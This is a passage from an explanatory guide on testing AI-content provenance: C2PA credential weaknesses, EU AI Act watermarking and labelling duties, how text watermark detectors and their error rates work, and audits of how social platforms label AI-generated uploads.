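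As a result, honest photographers also lost their credentials. Timestamps can help after a key is stolen, but they could not help here because the flaw had existed since the service opened, so no date separated good signatures from bad ones. Nikon told its users that the credentials on their existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance.

The revocation had taken effect by 22 September 2025. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), published that day, reported that Horshack's signed images already failed when he forced a validator to check for revocation. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. But they also write, in a summary dated 23 April 2026, that a validator was still accepting the certificate "over six months later", which fits September but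 not November.

Most readers would not have noticed the revocation, because the available validators did not check for it unless the user changed a setting. Horshack asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn the check on by default. When Golaszewski and colleagues tested Horshack's AI-generated picture months later, Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, but another conforming validator reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

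### An outside security analysis

Golaszewski and most of his colleagues work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. One co-author is from the US National Security Agency, and another, Neal Krawetz, runs a photo-analysis service and has been examining C2PA since 2021. The team studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. It also built formal models of the protocols, which are mathematical descriptions precise enough for software to search them for attacks.

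They read C2PA as making only two security claims: that a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credential, and that it can detect changes to the bytes the hash covers. They add three goals they think any such system needs. Generators and validators should agree on the timestamp, validators with the same version and trust lists should agree with each other, and a validator should detect a change to any byte of the file. They conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five.

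Their formal models revealed the problem with timestamps. The timestamp refers to the signature, but the signed data doesn't refer to the timestamp, so someone can replace it and validators will display the new date without any warning. An honest authority stamps only the current time, so a replacement can make a picture look newer than it is. For example, a photo of last year's flood could appear to be from this morning. Making a picture look older would require a dishonest or compromised authority. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend putting timestamped evidence inside the signed assertions, where nobody could swap it.

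Revocation has wider consequences, because a thief can sign anything with a stolen key that still works. C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect privacy. When a validator asks an authority about a certificate, the authority learns that somebody is looking at a file from that signer. The specification permits only these queries and forbids published lists of revoked certificates. Golaszewski and colleagues think lists would be better for privacy as well as security, because a validator that downloads a whole list doesn't reveal which file it is checking.

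Validators also contradicted each other, sometimes about whether AI had generated a picture. The specification makes this hard to avoid, because a validator needs to support only one version of it and may treat any part of a manifest it does not support as absent. Two validators can therefore follow the specification and still reach different verdicts on the same file. This is a serious defect in a test oracle, because the result depends on which conforming validator the tester chooses.

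The fault with excluded bytes appeared in a phone. UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which announced a talk by the same team in February, noted that C2PA listed Google's Pixel 10 implementation at the highest assurance level. The team found that the implementation complied with the specification. But the Pixel 10 Pro put the GPS position in an exclusion range, so the team could change the position recorded in a photograph, and a conforming validator displayed the false location without a warning. In terms of the four questions that a pass can blur, the phone met its specification, but the specification was not strict enough.

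Under the specification, a product *should* get a timestamp, store its certificate's status and, where possible, include metadata in the hash. "Should" has Bradner's meaning here, so a product can omit all three and still conform. Each exception has a sensible purpose, such as letting cameras work offline or photographers hide a location, but together they allow a product to pass while leaving out most of what a sceptical reader would want to check.

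Some credentials have also stopped passing validation as they aged. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. Golaszewski and colleagues blame such failures partly on expired certificates. This matters for election records, which US law requires to be kept for 22 months.

The paper's harshest criticism is that the programme certifies products largely on self-reported compliance, without examining how they function or reading their source code. That fits Trust Over IP's account of the first phase. The paper also says the programme has no defined requirements. This seems too sweeping for generators, since their makers have to meet published security requirements at each level, but it is fairer for validators, for which the paper reports finding no security requirements.

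In April the team wrote that C2PA fails to achieve its claimed goals, but the February announcement stated that it does achieve its "limited goal" of making assertions tamper-evident. The harsher April verdict seems to depend on counting compromised keys. The attacks in the April summary use a revoked certificate, a timestamp outside the signed data, or bytes that the hash skips. None of them lets someone without a signing key change a pixel covered by the hash without detection. A credential is therefore useful evidence that a picture is unchanged, but weak evidence of when and where it was taken.

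Version 2.3 of the specification and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of the suggestions made by Golaszewski and colleagues. According to the specification's version history, version 2.3 lets a product declare which version it followed. This should help validators interpret older files, but the declaration is optional and validators may ignore it. Version 2.3 also clarifies how to handle responses about a certificate's status and extends exclusion ranges to another method of hashing. The team found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA's July 2026 guidance, published eleven weeks after the team's summary, contains no reply to them and still presents a listing as an assurance of security.

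### Microsoft's more favourable view

Microsoft co-founded C2PA and has an interest in its success, but in the company's January 2026 report, Young and colleagues concede that a conventional offline camera cannot provide what they call high-confidence results. They want camera makers to build secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip that keep keys out of reach of the rest of the device. They also urge C2PA to ensure that certificates accurately represent a product's security, and to update the lists of trusted signers after incidents.

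Young and colleagues are more optimistic about systems that sign files in a secure environment, such as a company's own servers. If the company also embeds an invisible watermark that points to a stored copy of the manifest, a validator can recover the credential after someone has stripped it from the file. They believe that this combination can, under defined conditions, validate claims about a file's origin with certainty. They recommend that platforms and public validation tools show C2PA results by default and consider displaying only high-confidence ones.

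Golaszewski and colleagues, by contrast, advise against relying on C2PA yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. The two teams disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. An image generator that runs on its maker's servers can keep its key under close control, get a timestamp every time and have its software replaced overnight if there is a problem. Nikon had to deal with cameras that its customers owned. But the public depends on a validator to check even a file signed on the most secure server, so the "defined conditions" would have to include a validator that checks for revocation. A drafter can reasonably require credentials from AI image generators now, but relying on a camera's credential to prove that an event took place is much riskier.

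A reliable credential can still mislead. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal attacks", which make authentic content look synthetic or vice versa. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph of a beating might use an AI editor to change a patch of sky. The editor would accurately record that AI had modified the picture, and a careless viewer would dismiss the whole scene. The report recommends that validators show which parts of the picture were edited.

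### A checklist for judging a credential

A picture editor who receives the flood photograph, or an investigator who has to rely on it, can work through these steps:

1. Get the original file. If a copy from a website or messaging app has no credential, conclude nothing from that.
2. Look for "trusted", and find out whether the certificate comes from the official trust list or the frozen interim one.
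3. Use a validator that checks for revocation, with the setting switched on and a working connection. If it is unclear whether the tool checks, look for news that the maker has withdrawn certificates.
4. Run the file through a second validator from a different developer. If the two disagree, treat the result as inconclusive until someone can explain why.
5. Read the timestamp as the latest time by which the signature existed. Use other evidence, such as weather records, to date the event.
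6. Find out which bytes the hash skips. Disregard any location or other detail stored there unless a created assertion repeats it.
7. Separate what the signer asserts from what it merely gathered. A caption in the gathered list is only as good as the person who typed it.
8. Go through the edit history and the ingredients. If AI changed the picture, find out which part.
9. Look up the product in the Conformance Explorer and read the assurance level from the certificate. A product's maximum level may be higher than that of the copy that signed this file.
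10. Ask whether the signer could have known that its statement was true. An image generator knows that it generated an image. A camera can record what reached its sensor, but it may not be able to tell a flooded street from a screen showing one.

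## Testing machine-readable marks on AI-generated content

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated or manipulated. A *machine-readable mark* is a signal in or attached to AI output that software can detect. The usual kinds are signed metadata, such as a content credential, and a *watermark*, which is a faint pattern in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words. A screenshot drops a picture's content credential, and plain text cannot carry one, but the requirement still covers both images and text.

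The duty to mark AI-generated content has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, gave providers whose systems were already on the market until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). A provider that doesn't mark its output now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

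The Act also requires the provider's technical solution to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. A laboratory can't test whether a mark is robust until someone decides what it must survive and how often.

### What the Code of Practice requires of providers

The Code of Practice that the European Commission published on 10 June 2026 breaks the duty into measures. Signing it is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Code uses "will" for mandatory measures and "encouraged" or "may" for optional ones. It has no middle category like Bradner's SHOULD, which sits between MUST and MAY, but several "will" measures apply only "to the extent technically feasible", which gives a provider much the same latitude as SHOULD.

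| Measure | What a signatory has to do | How a tester can decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Marking | Attach signed metadata where the file format allows it, and add an imperceptible watermark to everything except very short text | Metadata: pass or fail. Watermark: needs an error rate, and the Code sets none |
| 1.2 Non-removal | Preserve metadata marks on material that users upload, forbid users to strip them, and offer no removal tools | Mostly pass or fail |
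| 2.1 Detection | Provide a detector for every kind of mark used, normally free, and a signed copy of the result on request | Pass or fail |
| 2.3 Clear results | Name the kind of mark behind each result and present it clearly | Naming the mark: pass or fail. Clarity: judgement |
| 3.1 Effectiveness | Make results that people can obtain and understand | Judgement, with no metric |
| 3.2 Reliability | Show low error rates on varied, unaltered content | Needs a threshold, and the Code sets none |
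| 3.3 Robustness | Keep up performance after ordinary processing and deliberate attacks | Needs a threshold, and the Code sets none |
| 3.4 Interoperability | Use established metadata standards now, and link detectors by 2 February 2027 | Mostly pass or fail |
| 4.1 to 4.4 Compliance | Document the process, test before release and regularly afterwards, train staff, cooperate with authorities | Documents: pass or fail. Adequacy: judgement |
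| 1.3, 1.4, 2.2, 2.4, 3.5 | Optional extras, such as richer metadata and a button that adds a visible label | No test |

Most content needs two layers of marking, metadata and a watermark, because no single technique yet meets all four of the Act's requirements. The Code requires only a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words (a *token* is a word or part of a word). Text inside a PDF or Word file can carry metadata, so it needs both layers.

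The tester can reuse the checks for content credentials to test the metadata. *IPTC's EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026), from a standards body for the news industry, concludes that C2PA is the only technology that fits the clause, although the Code does not name C2PA.

Watermarks are harder to test because the Code sets no maximum error rate. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no benchmarks are widely accepted yet, so providers will begin with their own testing methods. A provider can therefore choose the sample, the transformations and the pass mark, subject to later review by a national authority. This is not yet a conformance test in ITU's sense, because two laboratories could both follow the Code and reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

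### Who has signed, and what they mark

By September 2026, 95 organisations had signed the provider section. The European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. It does not list xAI, Midjourney, Adobe or ElevenLabs. These companies have the same legal duty if they offer generators in the EU, but must demonstrate compliance another way.

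Anthropic applies its marks worldwide. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, supported Claude models embed a watermark in all the text they generate, and files such as PNGs and JPEGs get content credentials. For six older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or either of two related settings.

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark for ChatGPT and for Codex, its coding agent, in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the watermark covers eligible users in the EU and will roll out over several weeks. Business customers who build on OpenAI's models can turn it on for selected models in any country, but it is off by default. OpenAI's images have carried both content credentials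 and SynthID, Google's watermark, since May.

If Calder builds its bank chatbot on an OpenAI model, the text has no watermark unless someone at Calder has switched it on. The tester therefore has to examine text from Calder's product, with Calder's settings, and cannot rely on OpenAI's documentation. For one of the older Claude models, a useful negative test is to change the temperature and check whether the watermark is still there.

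### How a detector finds a watermark in text

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced a scheme simple enough to work through by hand. A language model writes one token at a time and scores every possible next token at each step. Before the model chooses, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then slightly raises the scores of the green ones. If "big" and "large" would fit equally well and only one is green, the model tends to choose that one.

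The detector needs the key and the text but not the model. It recreates the division at each token and counts the green ones. If *T* is the number of tokens, *γ* the green share of the vocabulary and *g* the number of green tokens found, the test statistic is

z = (*g* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The numerator of z is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens written without the key will include about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A passage with 130 has z = 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 unmarked passages would score that high.

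The tester or provider has to choose a threshold for z. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires z to exceed about 2.33, which means at least 117 green tokens out of 200. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer writers but miss more marked text.

The formula also shows why short passages are hard to test. If 65% of tokens are green, as in the example, z is 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 2.1 for 50, which is below the threshold. The signal is also weaker in mathematics and computer code than in an essay, because there is less choice of words. After "7 × 8 =", for example, there is only one good continuation, whatever its colour.

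OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, follows the same pattern. Rijo reports that with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. At the Code's cut-off of 200 tokens, the detector therefore misses about one in five psychology passages, even when they are unedited.

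Images have more room for a watermark. The one in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* hides 256 bits in an image, and its detector reports a mark if at least 75% of them (192) match the expected pattern. An unmarked image would match about half (128). If its bits behave like coin tosses, the threshold is z = (192 − 128) / 8 = 8 standard deviations above that average, so false alarms should be extremely rare.

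The formula for the false-alarm rate assumes that each token is drawn independently. A song that repeats its chorus eight times breaks this assumption, because the same few green tokens are counted eight times. Testers should therefore measure the rate on real writing rather than rely on the formula alone.

### What editing does to the mark

If an editor replaces a random quarter of the tokens in the 200-token passage, each replacement is no more likely than chance to be green. The token after it also loses its signal, because its colour depended on the replaced token. A token keeps its signal only if neither it nor the token before it has changed, which happens about 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75). The surplus of 30 green tokens therefore shrinks to about 17, and z falls to 2.4. Since that is barely above the detection threshold, roughly half of such passages would escape detection.

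Rijo reports that OpenAI's watermark did worse in the company's own tests, where detection fell to 17% after 25% of the words were changed. The design is different, so the two figures need not match. But changing a quarter of the words is ordinary for a careful editor, and the Code lists word substitution, paraphrase and translation among the "typical processing operations" that marks should withstand. A text watermark that most passages lose in routine editing would fail a literal reading of Measure 3.3, though a provider can reply that nothing better is technically feasible yet.

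The mark is easier to detect after editing in longer texts, because the surplus grows in proportion to length while the chance fluctuation grows only with the square root of length. An 800-token article edited in the same way would still have a z of about 4.8.

*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) models an edited text as a mixture in which only some of the tokens still depend on the key. OpenAI's method limits how much the key can influence the choice of words, which weakens the evidence available to a detector. In the main case the paper analyses, no test can reliably detect the mark once the fraction of tokens that depend on the key shrinks past a certain boundary. A simple test that adds up a score for each token already works right up to this boundary. Better detection in heavily edited text would therefore need a stronger mark, which would interfere more with the model's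 choice of words.

### A test procedure

A drafter can turn Measures 3.2 and 3.3 into something a laboratory could run. For text, the clause might read:

*Clause C. The detector MUST find the watermark in at least 90% of unaltered 400-token passages and in at least the percentage that Annex 2 gives for each transformation. It MUST report a watermark in no more than 1% of unmarked passages. The tester must show compliance with 95% confidence.*

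The tester then proceeds as follows:

1. Record the version of the product and its settings. Repeat the test for any setting that a customer can change.
2. Generate perhaps 1,000 passages for each length, covering several languages and subjects, including mathematics and code.
3. Collect unmarked passages. Human writing published before the first watermarked models is safest, since a recent article may contain marked text. Output from other companies' models belongs here too.
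4. Apply each transformation in Annex 2 to a fresh copy of every marked passage, then apply a few common combinations.
5. Run the detector on everything without telling its operator which passages carry the mark.
6. Compare each result with the threshold fixed in advance, and publish the results separately by length, subject and transformation.

Annex 2 can start from the Code's list of transformations. For images, the list includes recompression, screenshots, cropping, rotation, and printing followed by scanning. For audio, it includes changing the pitch or speed, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. The Code gives no settings, so "JPEG compression" could mean a barely visible change or a ruined picture. *Authenticated Contradictions* shows how precise the list needs to be. Its three transformations are JPEG compression at quality 80, a 10% crop from the centre resized to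 the original dimensions, and a simulated screenshot that shrinks the image to 75%, compresses it at quality 70 and enlarges it again.

The separate results in step 6 matter because an average can hide a failure. A detector that finds 99% of essays and 41% of mathematical answers averages 70% on an equal mix, which is far from its rate on either.

The false-alarm threshold is easy to test because old human writing is plentiful. If a detector raises no more than 83 false alarms on 10,000 unmarked passages, a tester can declare with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1%. A detector tuned to exactly 1% would raise about 100 and fail, so the provider has to aim for a lower rate than it promises. A sample of 1,000 marked passages is enough to measure a detection rate of 95% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

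A laboratory can reproduce all of this closely. Unlike a signature check, a text watermark detector gives only the odds that a particular passage is marked, and Clause C concerns the proportion of passages it classifies correctly. The clause is still an interface requirement, but its test oracle is probabilistic in Barr's sense. The tester has the advantage of knowing which passages carry the mark, and so can measure how often the oracle errs.

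### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a newspaper runs 10,000 readers' letters through a detector that flags 95% of watermarked text and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If 1,000 of the letters are watermarked, the detector flags 950 of them and 90 of the other 9,000, so a flagged letter has about a 91% chance of being watermarked. If only 100 are watermarked, it flags 95 of them and 99 others, and the chance drops to about 49%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but in the second a smaller share of the letters is watermarked.

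In general, if *b* is the share of content that carries the mark, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that a positive result is right is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When marks are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate *f* helps far more than raising the detection rate *d*. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 and no improvement in detection, a flagged letter in the second pile would have a 99% chance of carrying the mark. With OpenAI's 17% detection rate for edited text and 1% false alarms, that chance would be about 15%. A drafter who has to trade one rate against the other should usually prioritize reducing false alarms, particularly where a positive result could get a student expelled.

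Checking text with several companies' detectors increases the risk of a false alarm. If ten detectors each give false alarms on 1% of unmarked text, and their errors are independent, nearly 10% of unmarked text will set off at least one. The Code's interoperability measure could have this effect, because one option it allows by February 2027 is a standard way to query many detectors. Another option is a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use. This would avoid most of the extra false alarms, but plain text has little room for a signpost. A drafter should set the false-alarm limit for the combined result, not just for each detector.

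Even a correct positive does not establish who wrote the text. Anthropic warns that people use Claude to proofread, translate and summarise, so a letter can carry its mark even when a person supplied the ideas and most of the wording. A negative result is also weak evidence that edited text is unmarked. If 10% of the letters carry the mark and the detector finds only 17% of those, about 8.5% of the letters it reports as unmarked do carry it.

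OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector can miss watermarks and give false positives. Approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use it. Anthropic restricts its text detector similarly, and the public tool described in its *Check if a file was made with Claude* reads only the credentials in files. The Code allows both restrictions for free-form text until more reliable detectors become available. Ball objects that a provider can fully comply with Article 50(2) while the friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. The problem is worse for text, because the friend could not check it even if they wanted to. But an open text detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would regularly lead to false accusations, so the restriction seems reasonable for now.

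### Missing detectors, contradictory marks and unmarked output

Some companies failed the much easier test of having a detector at all. The publication Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies after the EU and Californian rules took effect on 2 August 2026 (Indicator, *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*). Seven did not appear to have a dedicated one. Only one of the others had a detector that correctly identified every test image from its own generator.

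Indicator says the missing detectors seem to violate current law. That claim is stronger for California, whose law applied at once to providers with at least a million users, than for the EU, where older systems had until December to comply. Even for California, Indicator had to estimate user numbers from web traffic. Still, the test was about as easy as a detector test can be, because the companies' own generators produced the images. A regulator could repeat it in an afternoon, without a benchmark or any access to the companies' systems.

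Two working marks can also contradict each other. *Authenticated Contradictions* describes an experiment in which 500 AI-generated images were watermarked and then given a correctly signed manifest that described ordinary editing and did not mention AI. The manifest passed its check and the detector found the watermark, so the same file appeared to be both a person's work and an AI's. This did not require breaking any cryptography, because the C2PA specification does not require signers to disclose that AI made an image.

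The experimenters' solution is a program that reads both marks and compares them. It sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had been compressed, cropped or degraded like a screenshot. That perfect score comes from favourable conditions, since the experimenters used a single watermark and knew what to look for. An outside checker would need access to every company's detector. The experimenters also signed the images with a certificate they made themselves, which should produce only a "valid" result. To get a "trusted" result, a forger would need a listed product that would sign the picture without recording the use of AI.

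The comparison is still worth requiring because it takes little extra work once both detectors exist. When the marks disagree, the checker should report the disagreement and let a person work out why. The file might be a disguised fake, or a real photograph that someone has retouched with AI or falsely watermarked.

Deliberate removal and forgery are harder to test than ordinary processing. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks, and practical attacks have transplanted marks from one image to another. The Code requires signatories to assess such attacks but lets them decide which ones are plausible. An attacker with open access to a detector can keep altering a file until the detector no longer finds the mark. The Code suggests limiting the number of queries, and a tester can check that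 limit exactly.

None of this affects a generator that adds no mark. *Authenticated Contradictions* also cites a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues, which found adequate watermarking in only 38% of AI image generators and C2PA-style labelling in 18%. The survey predates the EU duty, so the figures should have risen since. Open-weight models are a more lasting gap, because whoever runs the model can often switch off its watermark. The experimenters disabled their image model's built-in watermark so that it would not interfere with their own. For open-source systems, the Code's rule against stripping metadata marks requires only a notice in the documentation. A provider can therefore pass every test of its own marks while other people run copies of its model that add no mark.

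## Testing the labels that people see

Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires a *visible label*, a notice or icon showing that content is AI-generated. Audio-only content needs a spoken notice. The duty falls on *deployers* (the people and organisations that use AI systems professionally), not on providers (the companies that build them). It covers deepfakes, and text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a deployer can't rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, because viewers would need a tool to find it.

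An inspector can see at a glance whether a video has a label. It takes longer to decide whether the law required one.

### Deciding whether content needs a label

Suppose the Northlight agency uses AI to make a video of a mayor wading through a flooded street. Under the Act, a deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI that resembles an existing person, thing, place or event and that someone would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The European Commission counts anything that could plausibly exist as "existing", which includes a fictional mayor but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower.

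When deciding whether a picture is a deepfake, Northlight has to consider the audience it can foresee, including children and elderly people who may be easier to fool. Northlight's intentions don't matter, and photorealism isn't decisive. Advertising is especially hard to judge, and two careful inspectors could disagree about many advertisements. A picture of a real car in front of an AI-generated mountain is not a deepfake if it doesn't mislead buyers about the car, but an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is may be one.

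Deepfakes in "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works still need a disclosure, but the disclosure must not spoil the work. Garina notes that there is no detailed guidance on what this lighter disclosure should look like. If a work is both creative and informative, the European Commission applies the ordinary disclosure rule.

Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review has to include fact-checking, so correcting the grammar is not enough. An inspector can check that an editor approved the article before publication, that readers can find the responsible person's contact details, and that nobody used AI to change the substance after approval. It is harder to establish from the paperwork whether the editor checked the facts.

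A drafter can separate the judgement from the measurement by making the publisher write its decision down:

*Clause D. For every image, recording or video that it makes or alters with AI, the publisher MUST record whether the item is a deepfake and who decided. Every item recorded as a deepfake MUST carry the approved label when a person first sees or hears it.*

Both sentences can be tested pass or fail. But a publisher that always answers "no" would pass without labelling anything, so a panel also has to review a sample of the "no" answers.

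### Measuring the label

The deployer section of the EU's Code of Practice offers three free icons: a basic one, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content that AI has modified. PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline* (2026) reports that only the capital letters "AI" are mandatory. Deployers may design their own label, and using an official icon does not by itself establish compliance. The European Commission's *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that, in user tests, the basic icon performed better on every measure when it appeared with a word such as "modified".

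The label must be visible on first exposure, with nothing covering it, and must normally be part of the content itself so that it remains when someone downloads or reshares the file. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* adds that the Code suggests the top-right corner for images and video. A video's label must appear at the start and again after each advertising break. An article's label belongs near the headline. Audio needs a spoken notice at the start, with reminders in long or live recordings.

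Requirements on size and duration are more open to interpretation. The law firm Philip Lee summarises the size requirement as "proportionate", and Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* (2026) describes a label that stays visible for "a sufficient duration". A drafter who borrows these phrases should add numbers for size and duration.

China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 sets requirements for visible labels that an inspector can check by hand or with a program. It took effect on 1 September 2025 together with the government's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*. The height of the lettering on an image or video must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side, so a label on a 1920 × 1080 video needs letters at least 54 pixels high. An image's label goes at an edge or corner. A video's label appears at the start for at least two seconds.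 The wording has to mention AI and say that the content is generated or synthetic.

The Chinese rules also require hidden metadata that marks the content as AI-generated, identifies its provider and includes a reference number. Platforms have to read the metadata and add a visible notice. If the metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the notice says that the content may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI, the notice says that the content is suspected to be AI-generated. The first two cases are easy to test with prepared files, but the third depends on the platform's detector. The rules also have a large exception that lets a provider supply a file without a visible label to a user who asks for one and accepts responsibility for labelling it, as long as the provider keeps a record for six months.

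| Rules | Who must act | What an inspector can measure | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 50(4) and the Code | Professional users of AI | The letters "AI", their position, and whether they appear on first exposure | Whether content is a deepfake, of public interest or evidently artistic |
| China: the Measures and GB 45438-2025 | AI providers, platforms and people who post | Height, duration, wording and metadata | Whether unmarked content looks AI-generated |
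| California: AI Transparency Act | Large AI providers since August 2026, large platforms from January 2027 | Whether a generator offers a visible label and adds a hidden one, and whether a platform shows the origin data | Whether a label is clear and conspicuous |
| India: IT Rules, as amended in February 2026 | Services that offer AI tools, and large platforms | The label, the metadata and the question that platforms must ask uploaders | Whether content appears real, and whether the label is prominent |
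| South Korea: AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Companies that offer AI products or services, not ordinary users | Whether a notice or mark is present | Whether output is hard to tell from reality, and whether it is artistic |

India's October 2025 draft rules would have required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the final rules only require labels to be prominent. That minimum would have been easy to check, but labels that large would have spoiled many pictures. South Korea's government promised at least a year without fines, so companies there have had little experience of enforcement.

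The EU places less responsibility on platforms than China or India does. Garina explains that the draft guidelines generally did not treat a platform as a deployer if it only hosted other people's content. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent markings on convincing fakes, made with AI or any other tool, among the measures that very large platforms may use to reduce systemic risks. European Commission (2026) lists 192 signatories to the Code's deployer section, including the National Bank of Romania and Lufthansa but no large social media platform. Google and Meta had signed only as providers.

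### How to audit a platform

If Northlight labels its flood video properly, viewers will see the label wherever the video goes. For everyone who doesn't, several platforms have promised to detect AI-generated uploads and label them automatically. An outsider can test that promise without access to the platform's software:

1. Generate realistic but harmless images and videos with several companies' tools. Include each way of using a tool, since the version for software developers may add different marks from the public app.
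2. Open every file and record its marks before posting it. If a file has none, the generator may be to blame for a missing label.
3. Add real photographs and lightly edited ones, to count false labels. Also find something that the platform already labels, to confirm that the auditor can see labels at all.
4. Post each file from a phone and from a computer, with the default settings and without declaring the use of AI. Then post fresh copies with the declaration.
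5. Look at each post from another account. Record separately whether the label is visible at once or only after a click.
6. Download the posted file and check which marks remain.
7. Publish the results for each combination of generator, device and platform, as well as the total.

Three generators, two media, two devices and five platforms make 60 combinations. Testing five files for each would require 300 posts, not counting controls. This is enough to find most faults in how platforms read metadata, because a platform that ignores a certain field will miss every file that relies on it. Testing a detector that examines pixels requires a larger sample, because its errors vary from picture to picture.

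### What the audits found

In October 2025, The Washington Post tested eight social platforms with a single video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The reporters confirmed that the file had a content credential, then posted it to each platform with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, in a description that viewers had to click to read. All eight platforms removed the credential in this ordinary upload, though one video is not enough to estimate a platform's usual success rate.

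Indicator ran a larger audit that autumn, publishing 516 posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest labelling rate for images, at 55%. The only videos TikTok labelled were those made with its own AI tool. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

For its second audit, in March 2026, Indicator created more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC (2026) compared the results with the metadata in the files and worked out several of the reasons for the failures:

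| Platform | AI content labelled in March 2026 | Likely reason for missing labels |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Reads content credentials but not the simpler IPTC field that Meta uses |
| Pinterest | 67% | Reads both, but not the more complex credentials that Google writes |
| YouTube | About 50% | Missed Meta's files; labelled all of OpenAI's |
| TikTok | About a third | Missed Meta's files |
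| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | Seems to read the IPTC field but not content credentials |

LinkedIn and Pinterest tied because each recognised two of the three companies' files. Both would have scored 100% if the auditor had used only OpenAI's tools, and LinkedIn would have scored zero if he had used only Meta's. The 67% score therefore depends as much on the mix of files in the test as on the platform, and it is a poor guide to the share of all AI content on LinkedIn that has a label.

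IPTC recommends that generators write both kinds of metadata, which would help platforms that read only one. This fix takes little work, and an auditor could repeat the test the next day. Separate conformance tests of the generator and the platform might miss the problem, because each could correctly implement the metadata format it had chosen and the label would still not appear.

These audits measure how many labels are missing. Counting false labels requires content that should not have a label. Kuipers (2025) looked at both kinds of error in *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, a thesis based on more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags. People checked samples of the videos against each platform's own labeling policy. On TikTok, many videos lacked a required label, and creators had added most of the labels that were there. YouTube Shorts had more labels,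 but often on videos that didn't meet its criteria. The hashtags limit what the thesis can show about ordinary videos, since creators who use a tag such as "#aiart" are already disclosing the use of AI.

### Audits since August 2026

Evidence from after the EU duty took effect is more limited. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study of Facebook and Instagram advertising from 509 brands by Resemble AI, which sells detection software. The software flagged one file in 11 as containing AI media, and only two of the 3,379 flagged files carried a disclosure.

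Resemble AI did not make the files, so some of its flags may be wrong. It flagged one in 11 files, which puts the total at about 37,000. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human-made files, about 340 of the flags are false, which still leaves only two disclosures among some 3,000 AI files. Errors of that size can't explain the low disclosure rate. The law might explain part of it, because only about 70% of the AI media was meant to look real, and even a realistic background may not make an advertisement a deepfake. The study is good evidence that advertisers rarely disclose AI, but it does not establish how many broke the law.

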